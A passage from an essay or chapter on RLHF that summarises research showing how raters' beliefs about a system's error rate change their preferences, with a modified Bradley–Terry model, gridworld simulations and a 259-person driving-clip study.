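Context can also change a rater's preferences by changing what she expects the system to do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, imagine a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Suppose a rater values a safe trip on the short road at 10, a trip on the long road at 6 and a fall at −90. If she expects the car to fall 1 percent of the time, the short road is worth 9 on average, so she should prefer it. If she expects it to fall 10 percent of the time, the short road is worth 0, so she should prefer the long one. Her values are the same in both cases, so a developer who saw only her choices could mistake a change of belief for a contradiction.

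Dandekar and colleagues build this into the Bradley–Terry model:

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = σ(α(A₁ − A₂))

Here A₁ and A₂ measure how good the actions in each clip are, given how the rater expects the system to behave afterwards, and α measures how closely her choices follow those values. In earlier models, she either judged only what happened in the clip or expected perfect behaviour from then on.

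The theory also defines the ideal beliefs for raters as those that lead to the preferences from which training can produce the best system. If the system will always make some mistakes, a rater who assumes it will be perfect will teach it to drive too close to the cliff, while a rater who is too pessimistic will make a capable system needlessly timid.

Dandekar and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting with error-free choices, that if a rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained system's total reward falls short of the best achievable by at most δ/(1 − γ). Here γ is the weight the system gives each step relative to the one before. With γ at 0.9, the loss could be as much as ten times the misjudgement.

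They checked the idea with simulated raters and an agent crossing a small grid with two cliff squares. When the agent moved at random half the time, it averaged −7.36 if the rater knew this and −8.45 if the rater assumed it never moved at random. Raters with accurate beliefs about the agent's error rate produced the best result at three of the four rates tested. At an error rate of 10 percent, though, the agent averaged 3.11 with a rater who assumed it made no errors and 1.47 with one who knew the actual rate, so the rule is only approximate.

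To find out whether real raters behave this way, the researchers recruited 259 people to compare clips of a simulated car. Some first watched the car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some watched nothing. Everyone then judged 15 pairs of clips showing legal driving, one faster and one more cautious. After checks on attention and data quality, the researchers analyzed 46 people per group, using only answers given with extreme confidence.

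People who had seen the crashes favoured the cautious clips more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. A random person from the crash group would be more cautious than a random person from the good-driving group about 65 percent of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched nothing.

The direction of the change supports the ecological reply, because a car's record of crashing is a good reason to want it to drive cautiously. The experiment doesn't show that people changed their preferences by the right amount, as dynamic coherence requires. Watching a crash may also make people more cautious about driving in general, but people who had seen the crashes wrote more critical comments about the car's skills, which suggests that their view of this particular car changed. The study didn't include ratings of chatbot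 answers.

As with Sen's tea drinker, a developer would need to know what these raters believed. Dandekar and colleagues recommend giving raters those beliefs by showing them examples of how the current system behaves, then collecting preferences in rounds as it improves. The examples have to be representative, because a company could otherwise hide the system's failures to steer raters towards the preferences it wanted.

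An annotator who expects a chatbot to invent sources has a similar reason to prefer its hedged answers to its confident ones, and she may switch to the confident ones if a later version is reliable.
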